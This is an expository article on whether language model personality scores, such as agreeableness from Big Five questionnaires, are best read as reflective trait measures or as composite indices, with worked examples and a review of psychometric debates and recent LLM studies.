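# Language model character scores as composite indices, and what they can support

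## What is the difference between a trait score and a composite?

A character score for a language model is a number labelled with a trait word such as "agreeable", "candid" or "cautious". Researchers have borrowed most of their scoring methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures people with tests and questionnaires. Typically they put each item of a questionnaire to the model, record the answers as numbers and average them. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) does this with the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness, and averages the answers separately for each dimension.

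The average is harder to interpret. It may reflect some attribute of the model that produces the answers, as a thermometer reading reflects the temperature of a room. Or it may be a composite, a quantity that exists because someone chose certain items and a rule for combining them. A consumer price index, for example, exists because statisticians chose a basket of goods.

### One set of answers, two readings

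*LMLPA* (2024) presents a personality questionnaire for language models rather than people. Four of its agreeableness items are shortened below. Suppose a model rates itself from 1 to 5 on each (the scores are invented).

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Puts users' needs first | 5 |
| Stays kind when the user is rude | 5 |
| Trusts users' prompts | 2 |
| Accepts users' opinions and refines its answers | 4 |

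The average is 4.0. On the trait reading, the model has an overall degree of agreeableness that raises or lowers all its answers, and 4.0 is an estimate of it. The low answer on trust is then an exception, perhaps caused by the item's wording or by something that affects only trust.

If the score is a composite, the four answers need not reflect a single underlying trait. Someone chose to group attention to users' needs, kindness, trust and deference under the name "agreeableness", and the answers average 4.0. The 2 for trust is then as much a part of the score as the two 5s. The grouping is odd, because a model could easily be kind to rude users and sceptical of what they tell it, and a developer may want that combination.

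### Three measurement models

Psychometricians make such a reading explicit by writing a measurement model, one or more equations that link the observed scores to whatever the scores represent. The trait reading corresponds to a *reflective model*:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on item i, so x₁ is the 5 for users' needs and x₃ is the 2 for trust. The latent variable η (eta), here agreeableness, is an unobserved quantity that the measurement model assumes affects the scores. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is the expected difference in the score on item i for a one-unit difference in η. The error εᵢ (epsilon) is the combined effect of everything else that influenced the answer to item i. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, add an intercept for each item, which only shifts its baseline, and assume that the errors average zero and do not correlate with η. In the example,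 if every loading is 1, every intercept is 0 and η is 4, the errors are +1, +1, −2 and 0.

The reflective model is attractive because, if it were true, it would let researchers explain and predict a language model's behavior. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this kind of model to capabilities rather than character. If a capability underlies the test scores, a researcher can explain why a language model succeeds at certain tasks and predict whether it will succeed at new, related ones.

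In a *causal-indicator model* the arrows turn round:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

The latent variable η is still unobserved, but now the n item scores are causes of it. Each coefficient γᵢ (gamma) is the effect on η of a one-unit difference in xᵢ with the other scores held fixed. The disturbance ζ (zeta) covers all the other causes of η. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of exposure to stress. Changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house are causes of stress exposure, not effects of it, and there are other causes too. For a language model, η might be the impression of agreeableness that users form. Kindness and deference would contribute to that impression, and so would things the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as the length of the answers. The item scores alone are not enough to determine the coefficients, because η is unknown. Henseler (2021), in *Composite-Based Structural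 Equation Modeling*, therefore calls for at least two further variables that are effects of η, except in the rare case where a researcher can measure every cause. For the language model, these might be two separate ratings by users.

A *composite* has the shortest equation:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

C is the composite and each wᵢ is a weight, 1/4 in the example. There is no disturbance term, because C changes only when at least one of the xs changes. Whoever builds the composite sets the weights rather than discovering them as effects. The builder can set them in advance or look for those that best predict some outcome, and Bollen and Bauldry point out that weights chosen for prediction may change if the outcome does. Henseler describes the parts as defining the whole. A composite on its own therefore cannot be false, though it can be a poor choice. No data can contradict its weights,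 whatever they are, until someone links the composite to another variable.

The components of a composite can be scores on groups of items. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses an agreeableness questionnaire with ten items each on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, half of them worded so that agreement lowers the score. The agreeableness score can be read as a composite of the four group scores, which form a profile when listed separately.

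Many authors use the word *formative* for both causal indicators and composites. Henseler traces this usage to Edwards and Bagozzi, who in 2000 looked for one term to cover both causal and definitional relations. The word now also appears in the literature on AI testing. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares a reflective model with a formative one and describes the formative variable as a weighted score of its indicators, which makes it a composite in the terms above.

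### Socioeconomic status

The standard human example of a composite is socioeconomic status, which combines income and education and is, according to Henseler, probably the best-known index in sociology. If a woman loses a well-paid job, her income falls but her education stays the same, so her status score falls by the lost income times the weight on income. No hidden quantity called status had to fall first and cause her income to fall. The index can still be useful without such a quantity.

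A score's label does not determine which measurement model applies. Bollen and Bauldry define status as a person's overall standing in a society's stratification system, and so treat education, income and occupational prestige as causal indicators of it. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, also allows a reflective version, provided that a researcher can defend a theory in which an underlying social position produces the schooling and the income. Both versions are coherent, but they use the same name for different things. "Agreeableness" can also be modeled in either way.

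When Spearman carried out the first factor analysis in 1904, he assumed that intelligence caused test scores, and most of psychometrics kept that assumption without stating it. The sociologist H. M. Blalock (1964, 1974) seems to have been the first to separate causal indicators from effect indicators. Bollen and Lennox presented the distinction to psychologists in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1991. In *Causal Indicator Models*, Bollen and Davis (2009) recall that interest seemed to intensify in response, although the 1991 article gave little guidance on how to analyse causal indicators. In 2011 Bollen and Bauldry argued that two categories were too few and separated composites from causal indicators. Psychometricians still dispute whether formative models count as measurement.

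### What follows from each reading

If a researcher deletes the trust item from the example, the average rises from 4.0 to 4.67. Under the reflective model, the new average is another estimate of the same agreeableness, usually less precise because it uses fewer items. Under the composite model, 4.67 is the exact value of a different index that excludes trust. Under the causal-indicator model, trust becomes part of the disturbance instead of a measured cause, and if it correlates with the remaining causes, the estimates of their coefficients may be biased.

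*The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* (MacCoun, 2013) emphasizes this difference. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists eleven criteria for substance use disorder, including craving, withdrawal and neglect of obligations, and any two are enough for a diagnosis. Analysts routinely report that the criteria form a single dimension, in which case they should be roughly interchangeable. Yet experts spend years arguing over which ones to include. MacCoun agrees with the experts that the criteria are distinct, and thinks a formative model better describes how the list is made. He calls such models "measurement by fiat". His equation has an error term, so he too fails to separate composites from causal indicators. The same test applies to a character score. If its builders would argue over whether deference to users belongs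 in agreeableness, they are treating the items as parts of agreeableness, not as samples of its effects.

The readings also differ over items that do not correlate. If one latent variable drives two items, and their errors are unrelated to it and to each other, the covariance between the items follows from the reflective equation:

cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ var(η)

With positive loadings, this is above zero whenever respondents differ in η. Uncorrelated items therefore count against a reflective model, and internal consistency, the strength of the correlations among items (often summarised by Cronbach's alpha), is a reasonable check on one. The components of a composite can be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated, so the index of status would still be usable in a society where education did not raise income.

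Applying the reflective check to a composite can seriously distort what it measures. In the usual case Kruasom describes, a researcher starts with a broad domain, deletes the items that correlate weakly with the rest, and ends up with a reliable scale for something narrower under the old name. High correlations don't prove that there is a trait either, because they can also come from shared wording or from response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says.

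Now suppose the developer retrains the model to trust users' prompts completely, and the other three answers stay the same. The trust score rises from 2 to 5, and the average rises from 4.0 to 4.75. In the reflective model, a rise in agreeableness should raise all four answers, each in proportion to its loading. A rise in only one is attributed to error, so agreeableness has not changed and the higher average is misleading. In the causal-indicator model, η rises by 3γ₃. The composite C rises by exactly 0.75, by definition.

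Bollen and Bauldry recommend this kind of thought experiment as a conceptual check. The researcher imagines a change in the latent variable and asks whether every indicator would change with it, then imagines a change in one indicator and asks whether the latent variable would change. With people, researchers can mostly only imagine these changes, but developers of language models can retrain particular habits, at least roughly, and observe what else changes.

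A trait score and a composite can be calculated in the same way. A researcher who assumes equal loadings and an index builder who sets equal weights both add up the same four numbers, divide by four and get 4.0. More elaborate statistics do not remove the ambiguity. In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone explain that Rasch analysis, which places respondents and items on a common scale, cannot tell a composite from a latent variable because it works from associations. They call for evidence about what causes the scores to vary, which requires manipulation. Kruasom extends the warning to model fit in general, because equations with opposite causal arrows can imply the same correlations, or nearly the same. Good correlations therefore cannot establish a reflective model, although poor ones can rule it out. To tell which kind of score has been published, a reader has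 to look at how its author uses it, for instance whether the author discards items for correlating poorly or uses the score to explain the answers that went into it.

### Who answers, and how

Correlations across respondents require more than one respondent, and it is not obvious what counts as a respondent when testing language models. A model comes in versions, which are fixed releases that differ because of their training. Each version answers in a context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the available tools, the language and the task. The same version may answer differently on a second try in the same context, because it usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution.

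Studies differ in what they treat as a respondent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, counted each of 56 models as one respondent and put every item in a fresh context so that no answer could affect the next. Serapio-García, Safdari, Crepy and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, also gave the items separately, but they opened each prompt with one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") to create variation in the answers. This lets one model stand in for many respondents. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* uses 275 written personas for the same purpose.

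Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate words on scales such as concreteness and morality, five times per word with randomness on, and also with it off. The five answers a model gives to one question come from one respondent, not five, and show how much that respondent's answer varies.

The latent variable η in the reflective equation has to vary across respondents, so the choice of respondent changes the hypothesis. Evidence that a latent variable accounts for differences among 56 models need not be evidence that one accounts for differences among 275 personas.

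The scores can also come from different kinds of item. With a self-report item, the researcher asks the model to describe itself. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) uses the Big Five Inventory this way, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and a five-point scale of agreement. A behavioural sample is the model's response to an ordinary task, scored for what the model did. For the kindness item in the opening example, a researcher could either ask the model how kindly it answers rude users or send it a hundred rude messages and score the replies.

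Some behavioural samples are easy to score, such as the lottery choices that Meyer and colleagues include, where the model either takes the risky option or does not. Free text has to be read and scored by a person or by an LLM judge, which is another language model. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 600 essays for or against Vladimir Putin. Anthropic's Claude then rated them on four questions, including clarity and quality of argument. The researchers ran each question in a separate branch of the conversation to keep the ratings independent.

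Any of the three equations can use self-reports or behavioural samples. An average of self-report items summarises how the model describes itself, but showing that the model behaves that way takes further evidence. An average of judged essays summarises behaviour as one judge scored it, and a different judge might have marked the same 600 essays differently.

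## Is formative measurement a defensible form of measurement?

Anyone can average a language model's answers. Psychometricians disagree about whether the average measures anything if no single attribute produced the answers. Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, counts most authors among the sceptics. One of the few exceptions he cites is the defence by Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, which they subtitled "A Minority Report". They answer seven criticisms that they found in the literature:

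1. A formative construct does not exist apart from its indicators.
2. The indicators are causes of the construct, not measures of it.
3. They give the construct several dimensions, which is a liability.
4. Researchers treat them as free of error, which is unrealistic.
5. They are inherently subject to interpretational confounding, a change in a construct's empirical meaning when a researcher estimates its weights against a different outcome.
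6. Their effects on different outcomes are not proportional, as a single construct would require.
7. Researchers should fix their coefficients in advance instead of estimating them.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos think the critics often confuse causal indicators with composites, use circular arguments, or blame causal indicators for problems that all indicators share. But they are defending causal indicators, and a character index is a composite, so several of their replies do not apply to it.

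### Is there anything to measure?

The objection about existence starts from the point that anyone who calls a score an estimate assumes there is something to estimate. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of a tester who concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane because he scored higher on an intelligence test. The statistical theory behind the test allows for the tester's conclusion to be wrong, and can even give the probability that it is. But the conclusion can only be wrong if John and Jane have true positions on intelligence that are independent of the test.

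They also consider the alternative, that the latent variable is just the total score. In that case, a test made of items a and b would measure something different from a test made of items b and c, and nobody could even state the hypothesis that all three items measure the same attribute. Adaptive testing, in which the examiner places people who answered different questions on one scale, would make no sense either.

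A composite does not meet this standard. Borsboom and colleagues describe formative variables as "a summary of these measurements". They point out that finding that socioeconomic status predicts health does not show that status exists apart from the income, education and neighbourhood the researcher recorded. The same applies to the agreeableness average of 4.0. Someone could record an answer badly or add the answers up wrongly, but there is no further fact about the composite to get wrong. The average also could not have caused the answers that went into it, as Borsboom (2006) says of scores built this way.

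In 2003 Borsboom and colleagues saw no a priori reason to prefer reflective models to formative ones. Borsboom took a stricter view in a 2005 book, writing that all measurement procedures assume an attribute that determines the scores. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, quotes this with approval and concludes that researchers should abandon formative models, which he and Bagozzi had treated as potentially viable in 2000.

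Edwards also argues that items cannot cause a construct if they are parts of it, because a cause and its effect must be distinct. If the items are supposed to be causes, the researcher has picked the wrong things, since a woman's income may raise her social standing but the figure she writes on a form does not. This is a problem for causal-indicator models of language models' self-reports. A model does not become more agreeable to users by rating itself 5 for kindness. Its kind replies might have that effect, and the rating is at best a sign of them.

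He suggests fixing this by putting a latent variable behind each item, so that actual kindness, rather than the rating, influences agreeableness. The rating is then treated as an imperfect reflection of kindness, which also answers the objection that formative models ignore measurement error.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos reply that whether a construct exists doesn't depend on the indicators a researcher chooses. One researcher might measure stress exposure by recording its causes, such as divorces, while another asks people how strained they felt, which is an effect of it. Neither choice makes the exposure more or less real. Critics often accept this. Guyon quotes Wilcox and colleagues, who wrote that constructs themselves "are neither formative nor reflective".

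Whether a cause of stress also counts as a measure of it depends on what "measure" means. In *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) discuss Bainter and Bollen's definition, under which variables are measures if they share "conceptual unity" and correspond to the meaning of the same concept, regardless of the direction of causation. Rhemtulla and colleagues call this perhaps the most liberal definition to date. They wonder whether enjoyment of reading might then be a "correlational indicator" of extraversion, since extraverts tend to read less. They would rather drop the word "measurement" for causal indicators. Part of the dispute is verbal, but the two sides also disagree about what causal indicators can accomplish.

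None of this helps defend a composite, which is nothing beyond its components. Its defender has to concede the objection and give up terms such as "overestimate" and "underestimate", because there is no "true" agreeableness for the index to estimate.

A well-fitting reflective model does not establish that the attribute exists either. Borsboom and colleagues cite Wood (1978), who had people toss coins and treated each toss as an answer to a test item. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, though presumably nobody has a coin-tossing ability that produced them. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, also cites Hood (2013) for the view that choosing a reflective model does not necessarily commit a researcher to the existence of the attribute. Researchers with a well-fitting model of agreeableness would still have to argue that agreeableness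 is real.

### The triple-barrelled question

Edwards's objection about ambiguity would apply even if existence did not matter. He imagines an item that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. A middling rating could mean that the employee is middling on all three, or excellent on one and poor on the others. Most survey designers would split the item into three, but Edwards argues that adding the three answers together gives a total as ambiguous as the single rating.

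Knowing the weights does not remove the ambiguity, because they are only one influence on how the total varies. For three items, Edwards gives the variance of a formative construct as

var(η) = γ₁²var(x₁) + γ₂²var(x₂) + γ₃²var(x₃) + 2[γ₁γ₂cov(x₁, x₂) + γ₁γ₃cov(x₁, x₃) + γ₂γ₃cov(x₂, x₃)] + var(ζ)

Here var is how much a quantity varies across respondents, and cov is how much two quantities vary together. For a composite, the chosen weights replace the coefficients γ and the last term disappears. If one item varies much more than the others, it dominates the total.

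Suppose an index of agreeableness averages three uncorrelated scores, for attention to users' needs, kindness and deference. Suppose also that developers have trained nearly all models to be attentive and kind, so the standard deviation across models is only 0.3 points for each of those scores but 1.2 for deference. The variances are 0.09, 0.09 and 1.44, so deference supplies 1.44/1.62, or 89 per cent, of the variance of the index and correlates .94 with it. Each component has a third of the weight, but a ranking of models by "agreeableness" would be very close to a ranking by deference.

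The builder could standardise the scores, so that each has a variance of 1, but the covariances would still affect how strongly each score correlates with the index. If attention and kindness correlate .8 with each other and neither correlates with deference, the index correlates .84 with both attention and kindness but only .47 with deference.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos deny that variety among indicators is a weakness. This seems right for causal indicators, because different causes can have the same effect. Divorce and moving house have little in common except that both expose people to stress, but exposure to stress may still vary along one dimension. The indicators in a composite have no such common effect, so a composite needs a different defence.

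The best available reply to this objection is that the builder of an index still has the component scores. A manager who gives one rating for three qualities leaves no record of the separate judgements, but the index builder can publish them beside the total, so readers can see which component accounts for a difference. The objection then applies mainly to reporting the total alone.

Edwards would go further and drop the total score. If a construct is only a combination of its measures, he recommends relating the measures jointly to other variables and treating the construct as a label for its dimensions. This is good advice for someone testing a theory. But a developer choosing among several versions of a model has to weigh kindness against deference somehow, and an index at least makes the trade-off explicit.

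### Why the model needs outside help

A comparison with a reflective model shows why the items alone cannot determine the coefficients of a causal-indicator model.

Suppose that three standardised items have correlations of .42, .35 and .30. In a reflective model whose latent variable is also standardised, each correlation is the product of two loadings:

λ₁λ₂ = .42, λ₁λ₃ = .35, λ₂λ₃ = .30

The only positive loadings that satisfy all three equations are .7, .6 and .5. A fourth item would produce six correlations but only four loadings, so the data could contradict the model.

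If the arrows run from the items to the latent variable, the correlations among the items contain no information about the coefficients. The items are inputs, and the equation doesn't restrict how inputs correlate, so every choice of coefficients fits equally well. Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that even with population data on all the causal indicators, a researcher could combine them in infinitely many ways and get infinitely many latent variables.

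This is why Henseler asks for two further variables that η affects. The researcher can then check whether they still correlate after she controls for the items, and attribute any remaining correlation to η. With only one such variable, she could not separate the unmeasured causes of η from whatever else influences that variable.

Edwards objects that researchers then have to add variables for statistical reasons, whether or not their theory calls for them. Someone who studies how stress affects health, and scores health as a list of symptoms, must still include effects of health in the model, even if those effects don't interest them. More damagingly, Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that once a correct model contains enough effect indicators, these identify the latent variable by themselves, and the causal indicators add nothing to its measurement. The causal indicators may still be worth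 studying as causes, as any other cause may be.

Defenders can answer that rules for identifying causal-indicator models exist, and that reflective models can also require extra assumptions or variables to be identified. A researcher with only two reflective items must add an assumption, such as equal loadings, or another latent variable. This answers Edwards better than it answers Rhemtulla and colleagues, because reflective models are still identified through effect indicators.

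A composite with weights chosen in advance avoids the objection because no weights have to be estimated. For the same reason, its builder cannot cite a good fit as evidence that the weights are right.

Even when a researcher adds outcomes, a good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose she forms five latent variables from a very short Big Five questionnaire and uses them to predict the five scores on a longer one. The model fits, and each formed variable predicts the matching score.

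Agreement between the two questionnaires' scores would be a good argument for using the short one in place of the long one, even if the short one's items hardly correlated with each other. It would be much weaker evidence that five attributes exist. Both questionnaires ask people to describe themselves in similar terms, so their scores could agree even if the trait names did not each correspond to one attribute.

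### One name, two indices

The outcomes used to identify a formative model can also change the meaning of its construct. In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) made this problem, called interpretational confounding, central to the dispute and concluded that researchers should choose reflective measurement whenever possible. Heise had already warned in 1972, in a passage Edwards quotes, that a construct formed from indicators is the composite that best predicts the outcome in a particular analysis. A different outcome may require a different composite.

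An invented example shows how large the change can be. Two teams build an index of agreeableness from the same two components, kindness and deference, which are uncorrelated across models. All scores and outcomes are standardised. The first team wants to predict how pleasant users find a model, and the best weights for this are .6 for kindness and .2 for deference. The second team wants to predict how often a model endorses a user's mistaken claim, and its best weights are .1 for kindness and .5 for deference.

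| | Weight on kindness | Weight on deference | Variance of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team's "agreeableness" | .6 | .2 | .6² + .2² = .40 |
| Second team's "agreeableness" | .1 | .5 | .1² + .5² = .26 |

The covariance between the two indices is (.6 × .1) + (.2 × .5) = .16, so their correlation is

r = .16 / √(.40 × .26) ≈ .50

Each index accounts for only about a quarter of the variance of the other. A model two standard deviations above average in kindness and average in deference would score 1.2 on the first index and 0.2 on the second. A model with those two levels swapped would score 0.4 and 1.0. The first team would report that the kind model is more agreeable, and the second team would report that the deferential model is.

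The disagreement would be much smaller if the components were strongly correlated. If kindness and deference correlated at .8, the same two sets of weights would produce indices that correlated at .93. The choice of weights therefore matters most when the components are unrelated, which is also when a reflective model is least suitable.

Howell and colleagues also question whether a formative construct can act as a "point variable" in a larger model, meaning one thing with its own relations to other variables. In the example it cannot, because kindness matters mostly for pleasantness and deference mostly for endorsing mistakes, and no single score can represent both patterns.

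Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the problem is a misspecified model. The same numbers support him. If kindness and deference affected both outcomes only through one latent variable, the ratio between their effects would be the same for both outcomes (the proportionality constraint in the sixth criticism). Here the ratio is 3 to 1 for pleasantness and 1 to 5 for endorsing mistakes, so a single latent variable could not have produced both. A researcher with enough data who put both outcomes into one such model would find that the model fitted badly. The two teams missed this because each looked at only one outcome.

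Bollen and Diamantopoulos add that reflective indicators are also subject to interpretational confounding. Bollen (2011) recommends that researchers check whether the whole model fits and whether the estimates stay reasonably stable across models before judging whether causal indicators are valid.

Rhemtulla and colleagues accept Bainter and Bollen's simulation finding that confounding arises only in misspecified models, but they expect researchers to keep misspecifying them. Their example is a study of whether time spent with friends, family, coworkers and online contacts affects well-being and the quality of friendships. To estimate the model, the researcher has to assume that well-being and friendship quality are related only through social interaction. That is implausible, and she may have wanted to find out how the two are related. If the assumption is false, her latent variable will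 represent whatever the two outcomes share, which may be very different from what she meant by social interaction.

Bollen's reply does not work for composites, though. He assumes that kindness and deference have actual effects on a latent variable, and that a correct model can recover those effects. A composite has no correct weights to recover, so the two teams have built different indices with the same name, and neither is mistaken about the size of an effect.

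### Fixing the weights in advance

Some critics recommend that researchers set the coefficients before looking at any outcome. Bollen and Diamantopoulos reject this for causal indicators. They seem right, because a causal coefficient is the size of an effect, and a researcher who sets it in advance is assuming a value that should be estimated from data. But the weights of a composite are part of its definition, so the builder may set them.

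If the two teams agree beforehand to give each component a weight of .5, they will calculate the same index whatever they predict. Rhemtulla and colleagues agree that a fixed weighting scheme does not allow interpretational confounding. Fixing the weights need not reduce accuracy much. In the example, the equally weighted index correlates .57 with pleasantness, compared with .63 for the first team's index, and .42 with endorsing mistakes, compared with .51 for the second team's index. The first team's index correlates only .25 with endorsing mistakes, so the equally weighted index is the better choice for someone who doesn't yet know which outcome will matter.

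With equal weights of .5, the kind model and the deferential model from the example both score 1.0. Weights of .6 and .4 give the kind model the higher score, and swapping those weights reverses the ranking. No outcome has determined the weights, so the builder needs another reason for choosing them, such as a judgement about which behaviour users should get.

Fixed weights also do not determine how much each component influences the results. Edwards's variance formula still applies, so deference will dominate a comparison of models that differ mostly in deference. Two models with very different profiles can also get the same total.

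Fixed weights also do not make the index a measurement in the sense that Edwards and Borsboom require. Rhemtulla and colleagues write that "nobody would claim that indicator variables 'measure' the composite they form". They are describing composites rather than criticizing them, and they regard measurement as one of several ways to make a concept usable in research.

### Usefulness before structure

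The personality psychologist William Revelle thinks his colleagues have worried too much about latent variables. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2024), he calls factors "convenient fictions", one of several ways to organise a table of correlations. He complains that psychologists have favoured internal consistency over tests that predict something useful.

Revelle disagrees with Jane Loevinger, who argued in 1957 that building tests for prediction contributes no more to psychology than rules for boiling an egg contribute to chemistry. He answers that boiling an egg is sometimes more important in practice than years of studying chemistry.

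He also has data against treating everything specific to an item as noise. Nine items on impulsivity had an average correlation of only .11 with one another, but when people answered the same items again several weeks later, their answers to each item correlated .52 on average with their earlier ones. If an item consisted of a stable common factor plus random error, the two figures should be about the same. The gap of .41 suggests that around 40 per cent of an item's variance is stable but specific to that item. A reflective model puts this variance in the error term, while a composite keeps it, which is an advantage if the specific content helps to predict behaviour.

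The preprint *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes* applies a similar view to the traits that researchers most often borrow for language models. Its author argues that the Big Five do not correspond to five biological, environmental or mental entities, and that the items overlap in meaning and affect one another directly. Summing the items is still at least as useful for description and prediction as a reflective model, but the author considers the Big Five hardly useful for investigating causal effects under either model. The author recommends judging reliability by whether people answer the same items consistently over time, instead of by Cronbach's alpha.

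Borsboom and colleagues object that someone who treats a latent variable only as a useful tool cannot explain why it predicts anything. Loevinger's complaint was similar, since a cook who knows only how long one egg takes to cook has little guidance when the circumstances change. Revelle's approach is reasonable for a developer who wants to know which of two models will do better at a familiar task and can check the result, but it gives her less reason to trust the same index on a task she has not tried.

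The two camps agree more about composites than about causal indicators. Edwards is willing to treat a composite as a label for its dimensions, and Borsboom and colleagues call a formative variable a summary. Bollen and Diamantopoulos distinguish composites from the causal indicators they defend. Kruasom, who accepts both kinds of model, adds that a rule for calculating a composite does not establish what the score means or whether it is valid. If one laboratory calls an average "agreeableness" and another calls the same average "compliance", both have the same evidence about the model.

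## Does the evidence favour reading language model scores as composites?

If researchers had good evidence that traits produce language models' answers, they would have little reason to read the scores as composites. Serapio-García and colleagues make the most thorough case that such evidence exists. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, they tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families against the standards psychologists apply to tests of people.

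### The case for traits

Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires (the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory) and 11 shorter tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. The researchers combined their 50 self-descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale to make 1,250 prompts. They reused the same prompts for every test, so each prompt could stand in for one respondent.

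The results depended heavily on instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Reliability averaged in the mid to high .90s for the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B, whereas Cronbach's alpha ranged from −.55 to .67 for PaLM 62B, which was not instruction-tuned. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better than smaller ones.

The researchers then checked whether the two questionnaires agreed. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the two scores for the same trait correlated .90 on average. A model that gave flattering answers to everything might also produce agreement, so these correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average. Both models passed, with gaps of .51 and .48. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with a gap of .28, although its two questionnaires agreed well (.84). The scores were also related to the other tests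 as one would expect from people. In the larger instruction-tuned models, for example, prompts that produced high agreeableness scores tended to produce low aggression scores.

Serapio-García and colleagues also changed the scores on purpose by adding adjectives such as "talkative" to the prompts at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the requested level and the score for the targeted trait had an average correlation of at least .80.

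The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), claims reliable and valid measurement only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". That qualification matters because nearly all the variation in this study came from the prompts. The correlations show that GPT-4o's answers vary together across prompts in much the same way as human answers vary together across people, but not that GPT-4o and Llama 2 differ along the same five dimensions without a self-description in the prompt, which is what someone choosing between the two models would want to know.

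### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

To study differences between models, Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models without self-descriptions and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people.

The method relies on reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less. A neurotic respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who tends to pick high numbers regardless of content will agree with both.

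Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

The midpoint of the scale is m, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is θᵢ (theta), and the response bias is bᵢ, which is positive for respondents who lean towards high numbers and negative for those who lean towards low ones. The noise is εᵢⱼ. This is a reflective model with two latent variables, the trait and the bias.

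Over many items the noise mostly averages out, so a respondent's average answer is about θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed items. Suppose model A has a trait level of 4 and no bias, and model B has a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1. Both average 4 on the forward-keyed items, but on the reverse-keyed items A averages 2 and B averages 4.

Because bias moves the two averages in the same direction and the trait moves them in opposite directions, their covariance across respondents is

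cov(forward, reverse) = var(b) − var(θ)

if bias and trait are independent. The correlation between the two averages is therefore negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait, and positive when they differ mostly in bias.

| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
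| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

For every trait, the correlation has the opposite sign in models from the one it has in people. Meyer and colleagues convert each correlation r into a share of variance with the formula (1 + r)/2, and conclude that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. These percentages restate the correlations, so they are not separate evidence, and they depend on the equation being roughly right.

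Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, still a long way from the human figures. Language models also handle negation unreliably, and reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", but leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items hardly changed the results.

A high share of bias could also arise if developers trained all the models to have nearly the same traits, because then even small biases would account for most of the remaining differences. This may be part of the explanation, since the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale. But their biases were also large. Among the 46 open models, bias declined only slightly with model size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait.

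The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. Meyer and colleagues tested only ten proprietary models, in April and May 2026, which they consider too few for standard statistical tests within the group. These models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. But one person's answers are noisy, and when the researchers used the average person as the benchmark, the proprietary models were more biased on every trait.

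### How bias can look like consistency

Before they calculate internal consistency, researchers recode the reverse-keyed answers so that a high number always indicates more of the trait. On a five-point scale a 2 becomes a 4. Under the equation above, two items keyed in the same direction then have a covariance of var(θ) + var(b), and two items keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of var(θ) − var(b). If a proportion p of the items in a long questionnaire are reverse-keyed, the average over all pairs is approximately

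var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² var(b)

When no items are reverse-keyed, bias contributes to consistency in the same way as the trait does, but the bias cancels out when half the items are reversed.

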